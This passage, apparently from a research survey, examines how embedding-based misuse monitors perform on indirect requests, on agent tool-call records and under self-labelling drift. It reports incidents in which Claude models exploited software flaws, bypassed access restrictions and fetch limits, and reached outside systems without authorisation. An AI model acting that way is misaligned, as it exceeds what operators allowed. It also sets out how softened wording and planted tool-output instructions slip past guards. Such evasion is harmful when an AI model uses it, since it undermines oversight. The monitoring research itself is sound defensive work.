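Latent Guard does as well as the best text guards on requests that the model refuses. Monitoring is most needed on the requests the model answers, and Latent Guard catches only about a quarter of those, while two of the text guards catch roughly twice as many. Loosening the threshold only partly helps. Despite an AUROC of 0.83 on the indirect requests, half of the answered ones still fall below the threshold on the model's harm reading when it is set to allow 10% false positives.

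MLPM wasn't among the seven. The linear probe is the most similar of them, because MLPM with squared distances also applies a linear rule at each layer. The probe did no better than Latent Guard. Some further evidence comes from the MLPM paper, in which Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave four language models the 754 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's test set and counted the harmful responses. They then repeated the count with a refusal given to every prompt that MLPM flagged. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

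| Model | Harmful responses alone | With MLPM | Share that MLPM stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 590 | 120 | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 381 | 138 | 64% |
| Llama 8B | 273 | 117 | 57% |
| OLMo2 7B | 157 | 110 | 30% |

MLPM has its best F1 on OLMo2, but it also adds the least protection there. OLMo2 already refuses most harmful prompts, and MLPM misses 70% of the ones OLMo2 answers harmfully. Another guard model judged which responses were harmful, so the counts contain some errors, but the pattern fits Karne's results.

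### Why the monitor and the model fail together

Karne measured how strongly the protected model's hidden states indicated harm, in units of the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1 on this scale. Requests that the model refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, rising with bluntness, while those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softened, the softer version scored 3.8 units lower on average. Softening a request therefore moves it towards the safe examples, at least in the one direction Karne measured. A distance limit might not set such a request aside, because it looks ordinary.

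The text guards, which run on their own models, have a similar weakness. Karne took the average difference between the hidden states of blunt and indirect requests inside Qwen3Guard and added it to the states of indirect ones, without changing the text. The share of indirect requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Qwen3Guard evidently used bluntness as a sign of harm. Karne notes that the experiment covered only one guard and one kind of intervention.

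This weakens the case for transfer made at the start of this section. Harmful benchmark prompts about fraud, violence and malware may resemble each other partly because their writers tend to state the harm plainly. If so, prototypes built from these prompts would work well on new subjects described just as plainly, but poorly on familiar subjects described discreetly.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried reading the hidden state at the end of a reasoning model's written reasoning, before its answer. This raised F1 by at most half a point on the larger models and lowered it on the smaller ones. But they tested this on WildGuardMix, where MLPM already did well. It is worth testing on indirect requests, where the reasoning might state the implied aim and make it easier to detect.

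### What retraining changed

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the requests and keeping 197 for testing. The table shows the share of prompts flagged, again with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. For XSTest, it includes only the harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Harmful, indirect, answered | Harmless, indirect | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
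| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on more harmful examples in their original wording helped only a little. Adding the other wordings nearly closed the gap, but the guard then began to flag requests for being indirect. Adding harmless requests in the same range of wordings mostly fixed this. That version also raised average recall from 44% to 55% on 24 benchmarks it hadn't trained on, but it produced more false alarms on XSTest. A further version, trained with harmless requests that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text, cut the false alarm rate there to 4.8% and still caught 88% of the answered indirect requests.

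The alternative of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reduced recall. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the guard seems to have learned that such text is safe.

Karne didn't retrain Latent Guard or the probes. A simple calculation suggests that the same remedy, using the same range of wordings for both classes, could help a prototype-based monitor, though it would require storing a few more examples. Suppose the first number in an embedding measures harm and the second bluntness, with a safe average at (0, 0) and a harmful average at (2, 3). With squared distances, the log-odds are $4x+6y-13$. A harmful request stated indirectly, at (2, 0), gets −5 and passes. A harmless request stated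 bluntly, at (0, 3), gets +5 and is flagged. If the operator stores both classes in the same range of wordings, the averages become (2, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and the log-odds become $4x-4$. Bluntness no longer affects the score, and both verdicts are correct.

This only works if the indirect request still scores 2 for harm. In a real model, removing the blunt wording may also lower the harm score, and moving the prototypes can't raise it again.

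### New aims in familiar words

The evidence suggests that these monitors can handle a new subject if the request states its harm openly and the language model's training covered something similar. They can also handle many misspellings and synonyms, though a determined attacker will often find an edit that gets past them. They do badly when a request only implies its aim, as the question about the gull's letterbox does. They probably do worst when the words give no sign of harm, as with copyright or the café reviews.

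Tolerance of small edits doesn't help with that last group and may hurt. Compare "Write forty cheerful reviews of my café, each from a different customer" with "Write forty cheerful replies to reviews of my café, each to a different customer." The two requests share nearly all their words, but the first asks for fake reviews and the second is harmless. Sourati and colleagues count a classifier as robust if its label stays the same when a few words change, because the right label never changed in their tests, but here it does. If the encoder places the two requests close together, the bound on small edits works against the operator, because both requests get the same verdict unless they happen to fall on either side of the boundary.

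An operator could add pairs of almost identically worded requests to the monitor's tests, with one request in each pair permitted and the other forbidden. A monitor that gives both the same verdict is wrong about one of them, even if it handles misspellings well.

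## Do these monitors recognise new misuse carried out through an agent's actions?

The two café requests differ in only a few words, but two agent records thousands of words long can differ by a single address and still need opposite verdicts.

When an agent calls tools, such as programs that send email or transfer money, the monitor receives a record of the user's request and every call and result so far. Each call may look ordinary, because the harm can depend on what came before it or on whom it affects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, send one recipient more than a set amount in a day, or send anything after the user withdraws permission.

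Suppose the daily limit is £100 and the agent sends the same person £40 three times. The third transfer exceeds the limit, although the call is identical to the first two. Likewise, sending an email becomes forbidden once the user withdraws permission.

A monitor that embeds each call and averages the results can't enforce a limit on the total sent to each recipient, because three identical transfers have the same average as one. It also can't enforce a rule that permission must still stand when the agent acts, because an average doesn't depend on order. No choice of prototypes can fix this, because the permitted and forbidden records have the same embedding. An ordinary program can enforce both rules exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and tracking whether permission still stands. A rule about personal information in emails is harder to enforce because it requires judging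 what an email contains, and prototypes could be one way to make that judgement.

### How an average hides the decisive step

Suppose an agent takes twenty steps to organise a surprise party for Maya. It checks calendars, books a room, orders a cake and emails the guests, but one of the emails goes to Maya. In the earlier two-prototype example, the allowed prototype is at (0, 0) and the forbidden one is at (2, 0). Suppose also that the encoder places the email to Maya exactly on the forbidden prototype and the other nineteen steps exactly on the allowed one.

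The average of the twenty steps is (0.1, 0). With squared distances, the log-odds are 4 × 0.1 − 4 = −3.6, so the record's probability of harm is 0.03, compared with 0.98 for the email alone. The record would pass even if it had only three steps. A distance limit wouldn't help, because the average is very close to the allowed prototype.

Real encoders lose less information than this. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 also averages, but over token vectors that already reflect the surrounding text, so some information about order and context survives. MLPM reads only the last token, and testing is needed to determine whether that token still carries information about a single address from many steps earlier.

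The monitor could instead score every step separately and keep the highest score. This avoids the dilution but produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it will flag 18% of harmless records with twenty steps and 63% of those with a hundred. Ray tested a small language model that judged every call an agent made in AgentDojo, a set of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%.

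Scoring each step separately also removes its context. The email to Maya has nearly the same text as the emails to the other guests, and it is a mistake only because the party is for her. It was therefore optimistic to assume the encoder would place it on the forbidden prototype.

Ray tested how much context helps, using 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair ended in the same call, but in one the user had asked for it, and in the other the instruction came from text that a tool had returned. A monitor that reads only the call must give both the same score, so it can do no better than guessing. Ray then showed three language models where each instruction came from and asked them to score the calls. With ties counted as half, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call higher in 50% of pairs, the 3-billion model in 56%, and the 7-billion model in 97%. The context was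 enough to tell the calls apart, but only the largest model made much use of it.

### The same case as a prompt and as an agent record

Suppose an operator has stored examples of chat users asking for customer data to be leaked. If an agent later leaks such data through its tool calls, these examples help only if the monitor represents the agent's record as similar to them. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether this happens.

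Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and kept the original prompts and, where available, responses. A language model then rewrote each case in other formats, as conversations, logs of one agent's tool calls and logs of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 texts, or about eight per case. They set aside 100 cases for tuning and, for each text from those cases, found the nearest other texts by cosine similarity. Same-Case@1 is the share of texts whose nearest neighbour comes from the same case. Cross-View@1 is the same share counting only neighbours in a different format, and Cross-View@10 is the share with at least one text from the same case among the ten nearest such neighbours.

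| Guard model | Same-Case@1 | Cross-View@1 | Cross-View@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.207 |
| Retrained on the new texts, without contrastive training | 0.181 | 0.271 | 0.542 |
| UniGuard, with contrastive training | 0.431 | 0.395 | 0.689 |

With about eight texts per case, a random neighbour would come from the same case roughly 1% of the time, so Qwen3Guard's 3% is close to chance. Pham and colleagues averaged Qwen3Guard's hidden states over all tokens when they plotted these embeddings. If they also did so when computing this score, that may partly explain the low score.

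In the middle row, the score rises from 0.181 to 0.271 when texts in the same format no longer count as neighbours, even though this also removes some correct matches. Many texts must therefore have been closest to a different case in their own format, which suggests that the embeddings partly represent format. A prototype built from chat requests would probably have the same problem with agent logs.

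Contrastive training addresses this by pulling texts from the same case together and pushing the others apart. For a text $i$ with embedding $z_i$, the training penalty is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other texts with the same case and safety label, the embeddings have length 1, and $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose there are only two other texts. If the matching one has a similarity of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the penalty is 0.21. If the two similarities are the other way round, it is 1.64. The small $\tau$ makes even a slight preference for the wrong text expensive.

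UniGuard also replaces the plain average with a weighted one, with weights learned in training. Each token gets a score $s_t$, and its weight is $e^{s_t}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. If the same method were applied to steps and gave the email to Maya a score 4 higher than each of the other nineteen, the email's weight would be 0.74 instead of 0.05, and the probability of harm for the whole record would rise from 0.03 to 0.87. However, the guard learns these weights from known cases, so it may give no extra weight to a new kind of decisive step.

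Even after this training, the nearest neighbour of most texts came from a different case. A monitor can still reach the right verdict if the nearest stored text has the same label but involves a different harm, so the detection scores matter more than how often the cases match.

### Detection scores on agent records

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose formats or rules differed from those in its training texts. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs an agent's record with a written rule the agent may have broken, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with custom rules. The table shows F1 for unsafe cases.

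| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard without contrastive training | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Contrastive training improves scores by 24 points on ATBench and 27 on PolicyGuardBench. The final scores are less impressive than these gains, because a monitor that flagged everything would score about 67 on a test set that is half unsafe.

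Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model, scored 9.8 on ATBench, whose format was unfamiliar to it. A score that low means that it missed nearly all the unsafe records or that nearly all its flags were wrong. It was also overconfident. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points, compared with 8 for UniGuard.

Letting a guard abstain when its confidence is low may not work well on a new format either. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of the tuning cases. At that threshold, UniGuard without its confidence training decided only 34% of ATBench, compared with 73% with the training. An operator who sets a distance limit on chat requests could similarly find that far more agent records than expected fall outside it.

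In one experiment, Pham and colleagues replaced contrastive training with the prototype method of Snell and colleagues, which trains the guard to place each text near the average for its class. With one average for safe texts and one for unsafe texts, F1 was 49.0 on ATBench, 46.0 on PolicyGuardBench and 53.8 on DynaBench. With a separate average for each case, it was 62.2, 62.3 and 72.4. Pham and colleagues conclude that a single average for all unsafe cases is too coarse, because the cases involve such different harms, tools and rules. The same problem could affect MLPM and Latent Guard, which rely on such averages. The evidence is indirect, however, because the guard used prototypes only in training, and a separate linear classifier gave the verdicts.

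UniGuard's tests also provide little evidence about new aims, because they mostly involve known kinds of harm in new formats or under new rules. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new subjects or tools. The format of the training examples mattered a good deal. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered the ATBench score by 4 points, while leaving out the original prompts lowered it by only 0.2. Larger guards scored about the same, and a version with 8 billion parameters scored 66.8.

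No one seems to have published a test of a purely prototype-based monitor on agent logs whose aims are missing from its policy set. The test would need to vary the aim and the format separately. For instance, an operator could remove every example of leaking data from the policy set, then test the monitor on leaks in both chat requests and agent logs. If it caught the chat requests but missed the logs, the format would be the problem. If it missed both, the aim would more likely be the problem.

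### Judging the text or judging the action

Ray tested a different kind of monitor, Llama Guard 3, on a curated set of 60 tool calls. It flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo it flagged only 54% of the malicious instructions, with a similar false-positive rate of 10%. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly cover the ways an agent can break a rule.

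The AgentDojo figure comes from 35 malicious instructions, so it is imprecise. Llama Guard 3 also saw only the instructions, without the calls or the surrounding record. An instruction to forward a file might come from the user or from an attacker, and a monitor can't tell which from the words alone. Some of the misses may therefore be cases that no monitor could have judged from the text it received.

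*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that judge content with monitors that judge actions. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent records and covers two threats. In one, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In the other, a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction, and the agent follows it. The table below gives AUROC for monitors that all use the same language model with different prompts.

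| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up tasks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation so far | intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation so far | the agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Current message only | the agent's current action | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On planted instructions, the monitor that judged the content ranked records little better than guessing, scoring 0.52, while judging the agent's action instead gave near-perfect ranking. On split-up tasks, judging the action barely reduced performance. The harmless comparison records contain the same planted instructions but show the agent ignoring them, so a monitor that judges the content finds something malicious in both groups. Even at its strictest threshold, the content-based monitor flagged 63% of the harmless records. An operator who wants to know about every planted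 instruction might welcome those flags, so the 0.52 partly reflects what Pramod and colleagues chose to count as harm.

A prototype-based monitor that embeds the whole record is likely to have the same weakness, because harmful and harmless records share most of their text and their embeddings could be very close together. An operator could instead embed each proposed action with a short note of who asked for it and whom it affects. The decisive details would then make up more of the text, but someone would have to test whether the encoder separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

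Karne found that monitors that read a model's hidden states missed most of the harmful requests that the model went on to answer. Such monitors might have an advantage with agents, because the agent's own model has to work out what to do next, but they might fail in the same way if the agent has accepted a planted instruction as legitimate.

Timing matters too, since nobody can recall an email after the agent has sent it. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the call that completes the harmful goal. With at most 10% false positives, the monitor that judges actions from the whole conversation caught 94% of the harmful split-up tasks, but its flags were timely on no more than 43%. It usually flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. On planted instructions, 95% of its flags were timely.

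To check an agent's actions before they happen, a prototype-based monitor has to embed the record again before each call instead of once at the end. The operator would then need stored examples of partial records, because a half-finished task can look quite different from a completed one.

### How much real misuse is new?

If most misuse repeats known methods, a monitor's failures on new kinds may matter less. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given some evidence that cyberattacks follow this pattern. In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as quoted in Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Earlier that month, the NCSC's head,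 Richard Horne, blamed the growing risk on long-tolerated vulnerabilities and said it was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also says AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals.

This is good news for an operator who stores examples of known attacks, but the NCSC was describing weaknesses in the victims' systems, not the requests that attackers send to an AI system. An agent can exploit an old weakness through a sequence of calls unlike anything in the policy set. Many of the attackers also use open models, which they can run without any company's monitor reading their requests. Attacks may also be changing. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber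 capability demands a response*, though greater capability doesn't necessarily mean new aims or methods.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models that operators had not foreseen. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact.

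These actions aren't misuse in the usual sense, because no user was trying to cause harm. A monitor that reads only users' requests would probably have flagged nothing. In the link-shortening case, routine steps such as shortening a link and opening a web page led to a forbidden result. Exploiting a software flaw, however, is a very old method, and an operator could easily have examples of it.

More serious cases happened during tests of Claude's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of them, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models were off, so the result doesn't show what a monitor would have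 caught.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Its task was to attack simulated targets, but the same commands could be a security breach if the target was real, just as the email to Maya differed only in its target.

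Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for more such incidents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because it looked for one kind of serious event, mostly outside normal customer use, it doesn't give a rate of misuse, but it does show how rare the worst cases can be. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million of those 481 million records.

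Neither the NCSC nor Anthropic gives the share of misuse that is new. The NCSC's evidence suggests that known attacks deserve most of the space in a policy set for cyberattacks. Anthropic's cases show that an agent can use forbidden means to pursue an ordinary goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that the company built after learning of the earlier incidents. It detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs and alerts a person. The operator of a prototype-based monitor could respond to an incident by adding its record to the policy set. UniGuard's results suggest adding the record in several formats, because an example in one format may do little to help the monitor catch the same behaviour in another.

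## What should happen to requests the monitor sets aside, and how do they change it?

When a monitor leaves a request unlabeled, the user is still waiting, so the operator needs a default rule that lets the request through or blocks it. A reviewer can examine the request later. If the operator then adds it to the policy set, the monitor may also label other requests differently.

### The default when nothing matches

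A request that matches none of a monitor's examples gets through if the examples are forbidden requests and is blocked if they are allowed ones. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a filter that companies can place in front of a language model, accepts lists of both allowed and denied phrases and measures each prompt's cosine similarity to them. It blocks a prompt that is similar enough to any denied phrase. If the operator has entered allowed phrases, it also blocks a prompt that isn't similar enough to at least one of them. The default threshold for both lists is 0.65.

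In an example from WSO2, a coding assistant has four allowed phrases, including "write code" and "debug this function", and a similarity threshold of 0.60. Suppose the eel-pie recipe in Morse code has a similarity of 0.2 to every allowed and denied phrase. The filter passes the recipe if the operator has listed only denied phrases. If the operator adds even one allowed phrase to these, the filter blocks the recipe and everything else unlike that phrase, with the message "Prompt did not match any allowed phrases."

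*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared these defaults at Uber for assistants that each have a narrow job. The test used 2,000 messages to and from four assistants, for office work, messaging, banking and travel. Some out-of-scope requests would have suited a different assistant, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking one. A language model judged every message against written descriptions, so the results concern the choice of list, not the quality of embeddings.

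| What the language model received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Forbidden list | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowed list | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, refined after its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Allowed and forbidden lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

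The forbidden list caught most attacks but few out-of-scope requests, because it described attacks and not the assistant's job. Adding it to the allowed list caught slightly more attacks and out-of-scope requests, but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. Pal and colleagues conclude that the refined allowed list works best alone.

That conclusion suits a banking assistant, whose permitted tasks can be listed on a page. Nobody can write a complete list for a general chatbot, and blocking whatever the list omits would cause the same false alarms as safe-only monitors, so its monitor will usually have to pass unfamiliar requests by default. For an agent, the operator could set the default for each action, so that reading a calendar goes ahead while sending money waits for approval.

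### Asking a language model or a person

The monitor can also escalate by deciding familiar requests itself and passing the rest to a slower but more capable judge. Pal and colleagues considered this design and three others. Comparing embeddings with stored examples was the fastest, but they rejected it because it required calibrating similarity thresholds and keeping a set of examples up to date for every assistant, and because it handled requests with new meanings poorly. A fine-tuned classifier did worse on assistants missing from its training data. The hybrid, which used embeddings for close matches and a language model for the rest, was more accurate than embeddings alone but required running two systems.

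They chose to have a language model judge every request. The model outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses its processing of the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. Excluding network time, a typical call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within about 61. These times weaken the argument that operators need prototypes for speed. The comparison of designs doesn't show how much accuracy embeddings lose, because it gives only grades, "low" for embeddings and "high" for both the hybrid and the language model. An operator who already runs MLPM could reasonably add a language model for unfamiliar requests and keep the rest of the system.

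Escalation helps only if the second judge does better than the monitor on the requests it receives. In an early test, the language model that Uber deployed approved 15% of one set of attacks. The guard models that Karne tested also missed many indirectly worded requests, including some that the prototype-based monitor missed.

A language model is most useful when a request's wording is new but an existing rule covers its aim. For example, it may well recognise that the question about the gull's letterbox is about breaking into email. If the policy doesn't mention fake reviews, however, a person has to decide whether it should forbid them. They can't do that in 25 milliseconds, so the default rule applies until they decide.

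### What review costs

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are a new kind of misuse, and the monitor sets aside 1% of ordinary requests and 60% of the new misuse. (These numbers are invented.) It would set aside 9,999 ordinary requests and 60 harmful ones, so about 0.6% of the roughly 10,060 requests would be harmful. At two minutes each, reading one day's requests would take 335 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people working eight hours each. The other 40 harmful requests would never reach a reviewer.

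A language model could read the set-aside requests first. If it cleared 95% of the ordinary requests and passed on 90% of the harmful ones, reviewers would see about 554 requests a day, and nearly one in ten would be harmful, but they would miss six more harmful requests a day.

Another filter, designed by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) in *JailbreaksOverTime*, examines what a prompt does instead of what it resembles. It looks for jailbreaks that work with any harmful question. It takes prompts that drew a harmful answer, swaps the harmful question for ten others, and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for an ordinary trained detector. The filter only finds new jailbreaks for known harms, so it doesn't help with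 a plainly worded request for fake reviews, which contains no jailbreak to test.

Clustering similar set-aside requests reduces the work further, because a reviewer can judge each group from a few examples. Suppose 9,000 of the day's 10,059 requests fall into 150 groups, such as recipes in Morse code, and a reviewer reads five from each. The reviewer reads those 750 requests and the 1,059 ungrouped ones, for a total of 1,809. If the operator then adds the harmless groups to the policy set, the monitor won't set similar requests aside the next day.

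However, a few examples can misrepresent a group. If 5% of the requests in a group about cafés are for fake reviews, a random sample of five will include none of them 77% of the time. The reviewer would then approve the whole group, and the operator would store the fake-review requests as allowed.

### How absorbed requests move a prototype

If a prototype is the average $\mu$ of $N$ examples, and the operator adds $m$ requests that all have the embedding $x$, the new prototype is

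$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{m}{N+m}\,(x-\mu).$$

Fifty identical requests added to 1,000 examples move the prototype 50/1,050, or 4.8%, of the way towards them. Some systems use a moving average instead, which gives each new request a fixed weight $\alpha$ and shrinks the weight of everything older:

$$\mu_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1} + \alpha x.$$

After $m$ identical requests, a moving-average prototype has moved a share $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ of the distance toward them. With $\alpha=0.01$ and the same fifty requests, that share is 39.5%. Unlike an ordinary average, a moving average does not become harder to shift as it takes in more requests.

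Even if new requests make up only 4.8% of a prototype's examples, they can move it too far when they are distant from it. In the two-prototype example, the safe prototype is at (0, 0) and the harmful one is at (2, 0). Suppose the safe prototype is the average of 1,000 examples, and the operator adds fifty copies of the Morse recipe, at (1.2, 50). The safe prototype moves to (0.06, 2.38). An ordinary homework question at (0, 0) is now 2.38 units from the safe prototype and 2 units from the harmful one, so the nearest-prototype rule flags it, even though the reviewer labelled every recipe correctly.

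Removing duplicates first would help, because the fifty copies would then count as one example and move the prototype by only 0.1% of the distance. If the monitor uses Mahalanobis distance, recalculating the covariance matrix would also help. The new matrix would include more variation in the second number, so a shift in that direction would count for less. But this would also make the monitor less sensitive to unusual formatting in general.

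The operator could instead leave the safe prototype unchanged and add a second one at (1.2, 50). The monitor would still judge the homework question correctly, and Morse recipes would match an allowed prototype exactly. But without a distance limit, the monitor matches every request to its nearest prototype, so any request whose second number is much above 25 would match the new safe one. A break-in request in Morse code, at (2, 50), would be 0.8 units from the new safe prototype and 50 from the harmful one, so the monitor would allow it. To prevent this, the operator also needs a forbidden prototype in Morse code. Karne similarly found that a guard needed harmful and harmless examples in the same range of wordings.

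kNNGuard treats each added example as a separate prototype, so an example mostly affects requests close to it. That effect can be strong because each of a request's thirteen nearest neighbours has a vote weighted by the inverse of its distance. A stored example at distance 0.05 has a vote of 20, while twelve others at distance 0.7 have a combined vote of about 17. One mislabelled example can therefore determine the verdict on near copies of itself, but it affects a distant request only if it is among that request's thirteen nearest neighbours.

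### When the monitor labels its own examples

An operator might let the monitor assign the labels to save reviewers' time. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) analysed a simple two-class classifier that labels its own inputs. Each class's mean is a moving average of the inputs the classifier assigned to that class.

Let $G$ be the true distance between the safe and harmful means, $d$ the current distance from the safe prototype to the harmful mean, and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests labelled safe that are actually harmful. The safe prototype keeps moving towards the harmful mean as long as

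$$\varepsilon > 1-\frac{d}{G}.$$

At first $d$ equals $G$, so any harmful requests mislabelled as safe start to move the prototype. Once the prototype has moved a tenth of the way, more than 10% of the requests labelled safe must be harmful to keep it moving. A constant error rate therefore moves the prototype only a limited distance.

The movement itself causes more errors. If the prototypes start 2 units apart and the safe one moves 0.2 units towards the harmful one, the boundary halfway between them moves 0.1 units in the same direction. The monitor now labels harmful requests in that 0.1-unit gap as safe, and they pull the safe prototype further. In the worst case, the safe class covers everything, and Hoang and colleagues note that only a return to the original settings can then repair the classifier. In a test on images, a more complex classifier that learned from its own labels did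 well at first, but after repeated passes through the same series of distorted images, it made more errors than a version that had never adapted.

In chatbot traffic, labelling set-aside requests as forbidden is probably more dangerous than labelling them as safe, because harmful requests are too rare to move the safe average much. Suppose the monitor in the invented example labelled everything it set aside as forbidden. Of the 10,059 new forbidden examples, 99.4% would be harmless, so the forbidden prototype would move towards harmless but unusual requests. The monitor would then wrongly flag more of these requests, which would be added to the forbidden examples the next day.

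Piet and colleagues found that automatic labels can nevertheless work well. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023, partly simulating when each jailbreak became popular. They trained a detector on the first month, using labels checked by people, and then retrained it every week on its own labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as when it used human labels throughout, while a detector that never retrained caught 95.8%. They attribute the success of automatic labels to how slowly jailbreaks changed.

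About one in six prompts in that collection is a jailbreak, so even if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, about 95% of its new forbidden examples would be correctly labeled. In the invented chatbot traffic, the same false-positive rate meant that 99.4% of them were wrongly labeled, so the encouraging result may not apply where misuse is rare.

Self-training also failed in the setting most like a prototype-based monitor. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

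| What changes in retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 3-billion-parameter model | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Only a final layer, with the model frozen | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing the model keeps the embeddings fixed, as in MLPM and kNNGuard. In that setup, training the detector on its own labels made it slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, while training it on human labels made it almost perfect. The embeddings evidently contained enough information, and the detector's own labels were the problem. Each result comes from a single run, and the detector was a trained layer rather than a set of prototypes, so the small drop may not be typical.

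Hoang and colleagues suggest limiting how far the means can move from their original positions and slowing the updates when they start to diverge. Their measure of divergence for a class is

$$\gamma = 1-e^{-D},$$

where $D$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the current and original means. It is 0 when nothing has moved, 0.22 after a move of 0.5 and 0.63 after a move of 1. The operator of a prototype-based monitor could calculate it directly, provided they keep a copy of the original prototypes and covariance matrix.

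### Has the monitor changed, or the traffic?

A monitor can get worse even if its prototypes stay the same, because people start asking for different things. In Piet and colleagues' collection, a fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The operator needs to distinguish this kind of decline from prototype drift, since restoring the old prototypes would fix only the drift.

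One way to tell whether the monitor or its traffic has changed is to keep a fixed set of labelled test requests and a frozen copy of the monitor. If the current monitor's scores on the test requests change, the monitor has changed, and if the frozen copy's scores on live traffic change, the traffic has. An operator who watches only the current monitor's scores on live traffic can't tell which has changed.

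Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a way to detect a change in live scores. It compares the most recent scores with a frozen set of earlier ones and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D_w=\sup_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

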